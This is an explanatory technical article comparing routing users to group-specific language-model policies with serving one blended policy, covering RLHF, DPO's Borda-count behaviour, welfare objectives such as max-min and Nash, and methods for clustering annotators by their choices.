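# Routing users to group-specific AI policies or serving everyone one blended policy

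## The choice between routing and blending

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A rule that assigns these probabilities is called a *policy*. Companies that turn such models into assistants train them further on people's judgements of their answers. These judgements differ because, for instance, some people want direct criticism and others want it softened. A developer who knows of such a split can train a policy for each group and send each user to one of them, which is *routing*, or serve everyone a single policy that compromises between the groups, which is *blending*.

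The problem grows with the number of users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the assistant too flattering, and it conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. In November 2025, when OpenAI counted more than 800 million users, its head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that some users want extremely direct and neutral answers while others want empathy and conversation. OpenAI responded partly with an update that let users choose from added presets such as Friendly, Efficient and Candid, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025).

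### How preference training works

Routing and blending start from the same training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert divides it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). First, the developer teaches a model that has learned to continue text to answer questions. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, which scores how much people like a response to a prompt. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

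Comparisons are used instead of a written specification of good answers because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Lambert gives an example of what a comparison can capture. A user writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells them they will be fine and to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other calls the stress a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run on the main points, and says it is fine to rest. The advice is much the same in both, so an annotator who picks one is mostly recording a preference about tone.

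To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it sets the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ at

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

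The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each comparison in the data, training applies a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.69 if the model scores both responses equally, 0.31 if it scores the chosen response higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response lower by 1. Lowering the total penalty over many thousands of comparisons moves the scores towards values that predict what people chose.

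In the last step the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the form that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses. Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, the model as it stood before preference training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), and it is zero when the two are identical. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. Push a policy hard enough towards high scores and it will find responses that score well and that people do not actually like, a failure that Lambert treats under the name over-optimisation.

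If the policy could take any form, the best one would multiply each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescale the results to add up to 1. (Halpern and colleagues write 1/β where this formula has β, so a large β in their survey means a policy far from the reference, the reverse of the convention here.) Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a blunt reply or a warm one, and the warm one scores higher by 1. The trained policy picks the warm reply 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 0.2. Because a modest difference in score can make the policy pick the same reply almost every time, it matters a good deal whose preferences the score reflects.

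Suppose half the annotators prefer the warm reply by a gap of 1, and the other half prefer the blunt reply by the same gap. The warm reply then wins half of 73% plus half of 27% of comparisons, which is 50%, so the reward model learns that the two replies are equally good. It would learn the same from annotators who had no preference. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Ordinary RLHF therefore already produces a kind of blend, even if nobody chose how to combine the preferences.

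### What counts as a group

A *group* is a set of users whom the developer treats as sharing one reward function. Every person could in principle have their own, but Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that one user's interactions are often too few to learn from, and that pooling people with similar tastes gets around this. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that separate reward models reduce the bias from pooling unlike people, but that each is trained on less data and so has more variance.

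Users can declare their group by picking a setting. A developer can also group them by a demographic category, such as age or country, or use an algorithm to cluster them by their past choices. These methods may group people differently. A demographic category is easy to name but may include people with opposite tastes. Clustering puts people who made similar choices together, but they may not recognise themselves as a group.

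Some users will fit no group, and they may not be rare. Simo's post reports from OpenAI's user research that most people want both directness and empathy, depending on the topic. They want more empathy on health or relationships and more directness on search or copywriting, and they prefer one assistant that adapts to several personas. She also grants that eight personalities (the default and seven presets) do not cover the range of human diversity. OpenAI is describing its own product, and the post gives no figures, but Xie and colleagues make a compatible point in their research. An expert and a beginner may want different answers to the same question, and so may one person at different times. People who open a therapy chatbot may share a preference only while they are using it. A developer can therefore sort either users or individual queries into groups and route them accordingly.

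### What each system needs when it answers

The two systems differ in the information they need when answering. A blended policy needs only the prompt. Its training took into account the groups' sizes and preferences, but its answer does not depend on who is asking. Routing needs both the prompt and an estimate of which group the user or query belongs to. The *router* makes this estimate from settings, past conversations, account data or the wording of the query, then chooses which *group-specific policy* answers. Routing is perfect if every user reaches the policy of their own group. *Misrouting* means serving a user the policy of a group they do not belong to.

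A system with several trained policies can either route users or serve them all one blend. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to deploy a set of policies trained for different segments of a population, including one of each kind. The system can select the policy that best matches a user's stated preference, which is routing. It can also draw a policy at random from the mixture, which is blending, because the draw doesn't depend on the user and everyone faces the same probabilities.

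A blended policy can still treat users differently when they ask for it. A user who writes "don't spare my feelings" has revealed their group in the prompt, and a single policy that follows instructions will adapt without a router. Routing and blending give different results when the prompt doesn't reveal the user's preference.

Park and colleagues compare the two approaches, which they call personalization-based and preference-aggregation-based. One practical advantage they give for aggregation is that it keeps the single model that developers already deploy.

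### The forms in between

Several mixed designs lie between a pure blend and a router that always picks one group. They can be ordered by how strongly the answer depends on what the system has learned about the user.

*Soft routing* can fall anywhere between assigning each user a single group's policy and serving everyone the same blend. The router outputs probabilities, say 0.9 for one group and 0.1 for another, and the system combines the group policies with those weights instead of picking the likelier one. If the router has no information about users, it can only use the population shares as weights, so everyone gets the same blend. When it gives one group a probability of 1, the user gets that group's policy alone. The system can combine policies word by word as it generates text. Xie and colleagues describe one such method, RLPHF, in which a small "preference control model" adjusts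 the predictions of several specialist models according to the user's context.

With *user-set weights*, users make the choice that a router would otherwise make for them. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting or emoji in the assistant's answers. OpenAI introduced them in December 2025, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. When a user asks for job interview tips, the warmer answer opens with encouragement and suggests a few strong stories, while the cooler one lists company research, practised responses and relevant examples in a neutral tone. The developer doesn't have to infer what the user prefers, however the settings are implemented. But people who never open the menu stay on the default, so they still get a blended policy.

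*One model conditioned on a group label* is close to full routing. The developer trains a single set of parameters and supplies the label as an extra input, so the model behaves differently for different groups. The technique also works for reward models, and Xie and colleagues cite work that conditions them on identifiers of Reddit user groups. The developer stores one model instead of several, and the groups can share whatever they have in common. But somebody still has to supply the label, and a wrong label has the same effect on the user as misrouting.

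### A running example

A small example puts numbers on most of this. A user pastes in a draft and asks for feedback, and the assistant has three possible responses. Response A is blunt and lists the faults. Response B is gentle, praising what works and only hinting at changes. Response C is mixed, naming the main fault plainly and also saying what is worth keeping. Two groups value the responses as follows.

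| | A (blunt) | B (gentle) | C (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

C is the compromise, which both groups rank between A and B. A member of group 1 loses 0.3 by getting C instead of A, and loses 1 by getting B instead. The losses for group 2 are the same with A and B swapped.

Group size matters, so there are two versions. The population splits 50/50 in the first and 80/20 in the second, with group 1 as the majority. There is no KL penalty, so a policy can put all its probability on a single response.

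If these values are Bradley-Terry scores, users' choices are noisy. A member of group 1 picks A over B in 73% of comparisons and A over C in 57%, so a single choice is weak evidence of which group a user belongs to.

The table also assumes that a value of 1 means as much to group 1 as to group 2, which comparisons cannot establish. Comparisons show only how much more a group values one option than another, on a scale that depends on how consistently its members choose. Adding or averaging values across the groups requires treating the two scales as equal. The example also leaves out any third kind of user, such as the people in Simo's account who want A for a work memo and B for a poem.

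### What the choice turns on

How much users would gain from a router that never made mistakes, compared with a good blended policy, depends on how good a compromise exists and which group the blend already favoured. Whether both groups would gain depends on the same two factors.

No router is perfect, though, so the choice also depends on how well a system can infer membership from what users declare, write and choose, including for users whose wishes shift with the topic, and on how much its mistakes hurt users. In the example, a user wrongly routed between A and B loses more than three times as much as they would under the compromise, so a router that is usually right could still be worse than blending.

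Inferring a user's group also requires data about that user. Simo notes that users differ in how much they are willing to let ChatGPT remember, and that some turn memory off and delete every chat. A router may have to infer something a user would rather keep private, while a blended policy doesn't need this data when it answers.

The last consideration is the effect beyond the individual user, and a system could do badly on it while doing well on all the others. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalising to each user risks narrowing the information people see and reinforcing the views they already hold. Simo shares some of that worry, and says that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her. A blend gives millions of people the same compromise, including those it suits badly. Whether routing would drive groups further apart than a blend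 would is partly an empirical question.

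## How a blended policy is made and whom it serves

To make one policy for everyone, a developer can combine the groups' rewards before training, or train a policy for each group and combine those policies. Either way, the developer has to decide how much weight each group gets. Two blended policies made for the same groups can behave quite differently, and one of them may give a minority nothing it wants.

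### Averaging rewards before training

The most direct method scores each response by its average reward across the groups and trains one policy on that score. If group k makes up a share w_k of users and values response y at r_k(y), the average is r̄(y) = Σ w_k r_k(y). In the example of feedback on a draft, the blunt response A and the gentle response B each average 0.5 in the 50/50 population, while the mixed response C averages 0.7. In the 80/20 population, A averages 0.8, C still averages 0.7, and B averages 0.2.

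With the usual KL penalty, the best policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with r̄ as the score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r̄(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r̄(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and put that into the training objective, average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reference policy cancels and leaves

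β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

A policy trained for group k alone has the same form, π_k(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r_k(y)/β) / Z_k. Now raise each group's policy to the power of its share and multiply the results. Because the shares add up to 1, the reference policy appears once, and the exponents add up to r̄(y)/β:

π_1(y)^(w_1) × π_2(y)^(w_2) × … = π_ref(y) × e^(r̄(y)/β) / constant.

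Rescaling this to add up to 1 gives π*. So training on average reward produces the normalised geometric mean of the group policies, weighted by group share. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to blend finished policies without further reinforcement learning. This requires all the policies to have started from the same reference policy and used the same β.

A geometric mean favours responses that no group's policy makes very unlikely, because a product is small if any of its factors is small. With β = 0.2 and a reference policy that gives A, B and C equally often, group 1's policy gives A 81% of the time, C 18% and B less than 1%. Group 2's policy is the same with A and B swapped. In the 50/50 population, their geometric mean gives A and B 21% of the time each and C 58%, compared with 18% for C under each group's own policy.

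### Drawing a policy at random

The arithmetic average of the same two policies gives C only 18% of the time, and A and B 41% each. Users get these odds if the system assigns each of them to a group policy at random, in proportion to group size. Both groups do worse under the arithmetic average, with an expected value of 0.54, compared with 0.62 under the geometric mean.

Social choice theorists, who study how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, call the extreme version a random dictatorship. The system picks one person at random and does whatever that person likes best. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that nobody can gain from misreporting their preferences to such a system, provided that the odds of being picked don't depend on the reports. They also show that a single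 model can match the system's expected results to any desired precision, so the developer doesn't need to store a separate policy for each person.

The weakness of random dictatorship is that it never chooses a compromise that nobody ranks first. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting welfare loss has no upper limit in the worst case, where a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They did not find that pattern in their data on choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, where random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

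Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so blending policies token by token can give a different result from blending them over whole answers. Drawing one policy for a whole answer gives a coherent answer, but mixing the policies' next-token probabilities with fixed weights amounts to drawing a new policy for every token. Feedback could then start bluntly and turn gentle halfway through a sentence. Similarly, taking the geometric mean of next-token probabilities and rescaling at every step doesn't generally give the geometric mean over whole answers, because the rescaling factor depends on the text so far.

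### Merging with weights for each user

Methods that choose new weights for each user lie between blending and routing. An early one, *Personalized Soups*, splits preferences into dimensions that users declare they want, trains a separate policy for each dimension, and merges the policies' parameters, so the developer doesn't need to train a new model for every combination of preferences.

Merging models' parameters isn't guaranteed to merge their behaviour, because a model's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations*, give the example of a user who asks for a humorous, harmless, non-technical poem about tulips. The humorous model might do well alone, but averaging its parameters with those of the harmless and non-technical models can remove the humour. Merging also requires the models to share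 an architecture and the developer to have access to their parameters.

Zhou and colleagues' method, Mixture of Preference Experts, merges outputs instead. A small preference control model, of the kind already described, resets the specialists' weights before each token, so the weights can shift within an answer, for instance towards the humorous specialist where a joke would fit. The control model has 160 million parameters and steers specialists of about 7 billion each. They tested the method on 50 prompts with eight combinations of preferences, such as concise, friendly and simple enough for a schoolchild. Averaged over the combinations, it beat every other merging method they tried, but only GPT-4 judged the results.

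Merging parameters does have a clear meaning in one case, when the models differ only in their final layer. Averaging the parameters then averages the models' scores for each possible next token, which yields the geometric mean of their next-token distributions. *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) builds on a similar idea. It assumes that every reward is a linear function of features the reference model already computes, and shows that each specialist's adjustment to the reference model's token scores is then linear in those features too. A weighted sum of a few specialists' adjustments can therefore be used in place of a policy trained for one user, and the system learns that user's weights during use.

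Chow and colleagues also bound how far the merged policy can fall short of one trained for the user. The shortfall depends on how well the specialists span the user's tastes and how closely the learned weights match those tastes. The bound stays above zero even when the specialists span those tastes fully, so it doesn't guarantee that the merged policy is equivalent to one trained for the user. The analysis also covers only changes to the model's final layer, while the implementation changes intermediate layers too. The analysis still gives the method stronger support than earlier merging methods had.

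MPO, in contrast, serves everyone with one set of weights, so it produces an ordinary blend.

### What pooled training does instead

Ordinary preference training pools everyone's comparisons, usually without recording who made them, and fits one set of scores to them. It doesn't average users' rewards, because it observes only their choices. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) examine what pooling produces when users' preferences differ. They focus on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

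They find that DPO ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is its win rate, the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative from the comparison data. Halpern and colleagues set out the proof for reward models, assuming unlimited data and a separate score for every response. At the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each response equals its win rate in the data. A higher reward score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by their actual win rates.

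Borda count often agrees with average reward. If users in the feedback example choose with the noise of the Bradley-Terry model, C has the highest win rate at a 50/50 split and A has it at 80/20, which matches average reward. But if users always pick the response they value more and the split is 60/40, A wins 60% of its comparisons and C wins 50%, so pooled training favours A. Average reward favours C, by 0.7 to 0.6. The two differ because a win rate gives group 2's large loss from getting A instead of C no more weight than group 1's small gain.

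DPO can also err by favouring a middle option. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but DPO favours medium because it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with either. Halpern and colleagues make the more general point that Borda count rewards broad acceptability, which can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

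A Borda score reflects not only users' preferences but also which alternatives happened to be in the data, however much data the developer collects. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top answer for 136. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar weakness, in which adding paraphrases of one response can change the scores of others.

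Depending on how the developer uses its scores, the same reward model can lead to a lottery between groups or a policy that serves one of them every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if a model chooses between two responses with the probabilities that pooled training predicts, people get, in expectation, the same welfare as from drawing a random annotator for each query and following that person's choice. This result assumes that the queries in training and in use are alike, and that preferences are linear in a fixed set of features. Without a KL penalty, the policy always gives the Borda winner instead.

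### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover the average reward from pooled data if the comparisons are anonymous, even with unlimited data. This is because the curve that turns differences in reward into choice probabilities flattens out. Once someone almost always picks the same response, preferring it twice as strongly barely changes their choices.

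Suppose a quarter of users prefer a warm reply to a blunt one by 5 units of reward, and the others prefer the blunt reply by 0.68. The warm reply wins half of all comparisons, as it would if all users were indifferent, but its average reward is higher by 0.74. If the minority preferred it by 10, its average reward would be higher by about 2, but its win rate would hardly change.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, pooled training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, with each person weighted by the variance of their choices. People who are unsure therefore count for more than people who are sure, and the weight of the most certain people falls towards zero. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of users prefer an option by a margin of 1 and 30% reject it by a margin of M. The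 option's average value is negative for any M of 3 or more, but pooled training still ranks it first, however large M is.

Their proposed repair, the sign estimator, penalises the model only for how often its ranking disagrees with people's choices, whereas standard training fits the probability of each choice. They prove that the sign estimator ranks responses by average reward if preferences are spread symmetrically around their mean. They also tested it on simulated users modelled on real people, whose preferences were not required to be symmetric, and disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%.

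But the symmetry assumption excludes an important case, in which a large group has mild preferences and a small group has strong opposing ones. In the 70/30 example, the sign estimator would still follow the majority, because the majority's option wins more than half of the comparisons. The estimator is an easy way to improve a blend, but it doesn't reliably protect a minority with strong preferences.

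Other repairs require some information about who made which choices. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator, instead of one, are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population under mild conditions. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons linked to the same annotator to correct DPO approximately. They also study data in which every user type judges every pair of responses. With more than three types, they find, any loss that trains the policy directly and is guaranteed to find the best one must discard all comparisons on which the types disagree. In a test on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, with three simulated user types, a loss of this kind raised agreement with average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. They suggest it may be more practical to train a reward model for each type and average those models. This requires much the same information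 about groups as training separate policies.

### How much average value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio called *distortion*: the highest average value any policy could have achieved, divided by the average value of the policy that training produced, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half of what was possible. Values run from 0 to 1, and a number s sets how consistently users choose, so that someone who values one response more than another by d picks it with probability σ(s × d). (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, which here already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.)

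If each user gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

This bound is about 1.08 when s = 1 and about 2.5 when s = 5. It rises with s because people who choose more consistently reveal less about how strongly they feel. Without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion is somewhat above the minimum and grows at least in proportion to s and at most in proportion to s². With a limit on KL divergence, which is closer to real training, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in s, and for some ways of choosing the pairs to compare, it is unbounded. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

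An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback stays at about s/2 in both settings. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any rival policy's responses.

A 2026 reply to these results traced RLHF's exponential loss to a narrower cause. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (including Nika Haghtalab, who also worked on the original paper), analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. It finds that the loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the reference policy tends to give. The mismatch hurts because a response can earn its score by beating alternatives that the model would rarely have given. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly as s × B, where B limits how far the two distributions differ on a logarithmic scale. If the distributions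 are the same, distortion is proportional to s, which is the best possible rate up to a constant.

The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. That seems right for average value, and it gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are about to train. But distortion measures only the average. In the 80/20 population, a policy that always gives A has the highest average value, so it scores perfectly on distortion even though group 2 gets zero. Nash learning would also choose A, because A wins most of its comparisons with both B and C.

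### Choosing whom the blend protects

A developer who cares about group 2 needs a different objective. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early and influential one. The method infers several reward models from the comparisons, then trains a single policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off, with the usual KL penalty.

Wang and colleagues show that the max-min policy is also a geometric mean of the group policies, with weights set by an optimisation instead of by group sizes. In the feedback example, each weight is one half whether group 2 makes up 50% or 20% of users. MPO finds the weights by sampling responses and adjusting them step by step. Wang and colleagues report results at least comparable to MaxMin-RLHF using much less computation.

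The *Nash objective* is a middle course, unrelated to Nash learning. It maximises the product of the groups' values, each raised to the power of the group's share. The product is zero if any group gets nothing, so the objective never abandons a group completely, but it still favours larger ones. Let a be the probability of A in the 80/20 population, with C taking up the rest. B has no place in this mix, because swapping equal parts of A and B for C would benefit both groups. Group 1 gets 0.7 + 0.3a and group 2 gets 0.7(1 − a), so the developer maximises

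(0.7 + 0.3a)^0.8 × (0.7(1 − a))^0.2.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.24 / (0.7 + 0.3a) = 0.2 / (1 − a), which means a = 1/3. The 80/20 population, without regularisation, then has these outcomes:

| Rule | Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Max-min | always C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Nash | one third A, two thirds C | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
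| Random assignment by share | 80% A, 20% B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

Random assignment is hard to defend here. It gives group 1 the same 0.8 as the Nash policy and group 2 less than half as much, because it does not use the one response that both groups like. It may still look fair, since each group gets its preferred response in proportion to its size.

Choosing among the other three rules is a value judgement. A developer could also guarantee each person or group a minimum level of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare under such a guarantee, which amounts to giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below the minimum. For example, if group 2 must get at least 0.35, the best policy gives A half the time and C the other half. Group 1 then gets 0.85 and the average is 0.75.

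Max-min and Nash also need a common zero point, which comparisons don't provide. Subtracting 1 from all of group 2's values leaves its predicted choices unchanged, yet max-min switches from C to B because group 2 now looks worse off under every policy. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, weighted averages are the only way to combine the groups' rewards that avoids this problem, and they recommend the plain average for that reason. Wang and colleagues address the problem by putting every group's reward on a scale set by how much that group's own policy departs from the reference. This makes the calculation well defined, but the scale is a convention and can't establish which group is really worse off.

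### When a blend is a compromise

With an 80/20 split, averaging rewards produces a policy that always gives A, just as group 1's own policy would, so it isn't a real compromise. Whether averaging produces one depends on the value of C and the size of the majority. If C is worth 0.7 to both groups, averaging picks C as long as neither group exceeds 70% of users. Above that, it picks the majority's favourite. The Nash policy also starts to change at 70%, but it shifts gradually from C towards A as the majority grows.

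If the compromise C were worth less than 0.5 to both groups, an even lottery between A and B would be better even under max-min, because it would give each group 0.5. This could easily happen with feedback, where a mixed reply might hedge so much that people who want bluntness find it evasive, while people who want gentleness still find it hurtful. Merging parameters or mixing tokens could produce such a reply even when a good compromise exists, because neither operation checks whether anyone likes the result.

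Evidence from real annotators suggests that a blended policy can leave some people worse off than a random choice between responses would. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences for 2,387 people who had compared language model responses, and calculated each person's welfare under different blends. Some people fell below the random-choice level under average reward, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship. A floor on welfare removed the worst outcomes but lowered average welfare, because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to accommodate without reducing the average. The calculation summarises each person's taste in 15 features, so it is better evidence that such people exist than of how many there are.

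A separate policy looks most attractive for these people, but how attractive depends on the blend they would otherwise get. In the 80/20 example, a member of group 2 who moved to their own group's policy would gain 1 if the blend maximised average reward, but only 0.3 if it maximised the worst-off group's reward.

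## How group-specific policies are trained

To train a policy for one group, a developer needs comparisons from that group's members. If the groups are declared or demographic, the developer splits the comparisons by group and runs ordinary preference training on each part, starting from the same reference policy each time. If nobody knows the groups in advance, the task is harder because the developer has to work out from the same comparisons both which people belong to the same group and what each group wants, and each answer depends on the other.

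### Clustering users by their choices

Park and colleagues handle both at once. They look for K reward models, where K is a number the developer picks, that maximise

Σ_i max_k Σ_j log P_k(choice j of user i).

P_k is the probability that model k assigns to the choice the user made. The inner sum measures how well model k fits all of user i's choices, the maximum picks the best-fitting model for each user, and the outer sum adds the resulting scores across users.

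A developer can search for this maximum by alternating between two steps, as in k-means clustering. Starting with K models, the developer assigns each user to the model that best explains their comparisons, then retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps. If both steps are exact, neither can lower the total, so the process converges, though not necessarily to the best grouping.

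Park and colleagues first use everyone's comparisons to learn a short list of features that describe responses, then model each group's reward as a weighted sum of those features. Only the weights differ between groups, so a small group benefits from the other groups' data on which features matter.

Their practical algorithm, ClusterDPO, does without reward models. Because the formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward, a policy π_k already predicts choices. The probability that a member of group k picks y over y′ is

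σ(β log(π_k(y) / π_ref(y)) − β log(π_k(y′) / π_ref(y′))).

In the feedback example with β = 0.2, group 1's policy gives the blunt response A about 148 times as often as the gentle response B, and 0.2 × log 148 recovers the true gap of 1. A policy can therefore stand in for a reward model when the algorithm decides who belongs where. ClusterDPO runs as follows:

1. Pick K users at random and train one policy on each one's comparisons. Assign everybody else at random.
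2. Draw K users at random and move each to the policy that makes their choices most probable.
3. Train each policy for a few steps on the drawn users who now belong to it, then return to step 2.
4. After the last round, assign every user to their best-fitting policy.

The random start matters because, in the 80/20 population with K = 2, both starting users come from the same group 68% of the time, and the two policies then begin nearly identical. Later rounds may make them differ more, but it seems prudent to run the procedure several times and keep the run with the best fit.

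Park and colleagues tested clustered reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, but did not test policies trained from those models. They used 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five most active annotators and grouped the annotators into two clusters. With Llama 3 8B, both the clustered models and separate models for each annotator predicted held-out choices significantly better than one pooled reward model. The result is encouraging, but few users of an assistant will supply five thousand comparisons, and five people are too few to show what clusters would look like in a large population.

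### Soft assignment

Assigning each user wholly to one cluster distorts the clusters when there are few comparisons per user. Suppose half the users belong to group 1, which prefers A to B by a reward gap of 1, and half belong to group 2, which prefers B by the same gap. Users choose with Bradley-Terry noise, and each compares A with B three times. Clustering puts everyone who picked A at least twice in one cluster, and about 82% of its members belong to group 1. Members of this cluster picked A 80% of the time, compared with 73% for group 1, because the cluster excludes group 1 members who mostly picked B and includes group 2 members who mostly picked A. The reward model therefore learns a gap of 1.4 instead of 1, and the policy is more extreme than the group it serves. With nine comparisons per user, 93% of users end up in the right cluster and the distortion is smaller.

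Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for hidden categories, avoids this by giving each user a probability of belonging to each group. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis apply it to DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), and call the result EM-DPO. Let L_ik be the probability of all of user i's choices under policy k, and η_k the current estimate of group k's share. The expectation step gives user i a weight in each group:

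γ_ik = η_k L_ik / Σ_m η_m L_im.

The maximisation step sets each share η_k to the average of γ_ik over all users. It also trains each policy k on everyone's comparisons, weighting user i's by γ_ik. The two steps then repeat.

In the example, each choice of A over B multiplies the odds that a user belongs to group 1 by e, and each choice of B divides them by e. In the 50/50 population, someone who picks A four times out of five has odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, of belonging to group 1, so their comparisons count 95% towards group 1's policy and 5% towards group 2's.

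Each group's share of the population matters most for ambiguous users. For a user who picks B three times out of five, the correct weight in group 2 is 73% if the groups are equal in size, but only 40% if group 2 makes up a fifth of the population. Soft assignment takes more compute than hard assignment because it trains every policy on every comparison, while hard assignment uses each comparison to train only one.

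### What comparisons can reveal about hidden groups

No clustering method works if each user gives a single comparison, because a divided population then looks the same as an indifferent one. Hard clustering would put everyone who picked A in one cluster and everyone who picked B in the other, and training would increase the estimated gap between A and B in each cluster without limit.

Data with one comparison per user cannot distinguish two opposed groups from one group that mildly prefers the compromise, no matter how many users there are or which pairs they compare. In the 50/50 population, A and B each win half their comparisons with each other, and the mixed response C wins 54.7% of its comparisons with either. A population of identical users who value A and B at 0 and C at 0.19 produces the same win rates.

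Several comparisons per user show that people differ, but may not show how they differ. Suppose each user compares A with B three times. The two groups, who pick A 73% and 27% of the time, would produce the same record as a population in which half the users are indifferent and two smaller groups, a quarter each, pick A 83% and 17% of the time. Three choices on one pair reveal only the mean, spread and skew of people's choice probabilities. These are the same in both populations, so a developer could reasonably conclude that there are two groups when there are three.

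Chidambaram and colleagues prove more generally that if each user gives a limited number of binary comparisons, the data can fail to identify the hidden types, even with unlimited users. Halpern and colleagues show that two comparisons per annotator can be enough, but their result relies on extra conditions on the population, which a developer can't easily check.

As a remedy, Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each user to rank three responses. They show that rankings of three or more responses, even incomplete ones, identify the types. A ranking carries more information because it records one person's view of several alternatives together. In the running example, both real groups put C in the middle. If users rank all three responses with the same kind of noise, C comes second 39% of the time, compared with 34% in the population of identical users that had the same win rates. Several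 hundred rankings would be enough to notice that difference, which no number of single comparisons could reveal. Ranking three responses takes more effort than comparing two, but if a developer wants to discover groups, it is probably a better use of annotators' time than collecting more comparisons from new people.

### How many groups to keep

Even with good data, the developer has to choose K, which means trading the bias from pooling unlike people against the variance from having less data per cluster. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss, measured as how far the average user's value falls short of what a policy made for that user could give. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the loss is at most of the order

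(K × d × log(n/d) / n + D_K²)^(1/4),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per user, and D_K is the average mismatch between users and their clusters. To measure the mismatch, take the reward function that predicts a user's choices and the cluster's choices most unequally, and record the difference in fit. The first term is the variance and grows with K. The second is the bias, and it shrinks as clusters become more uniform.

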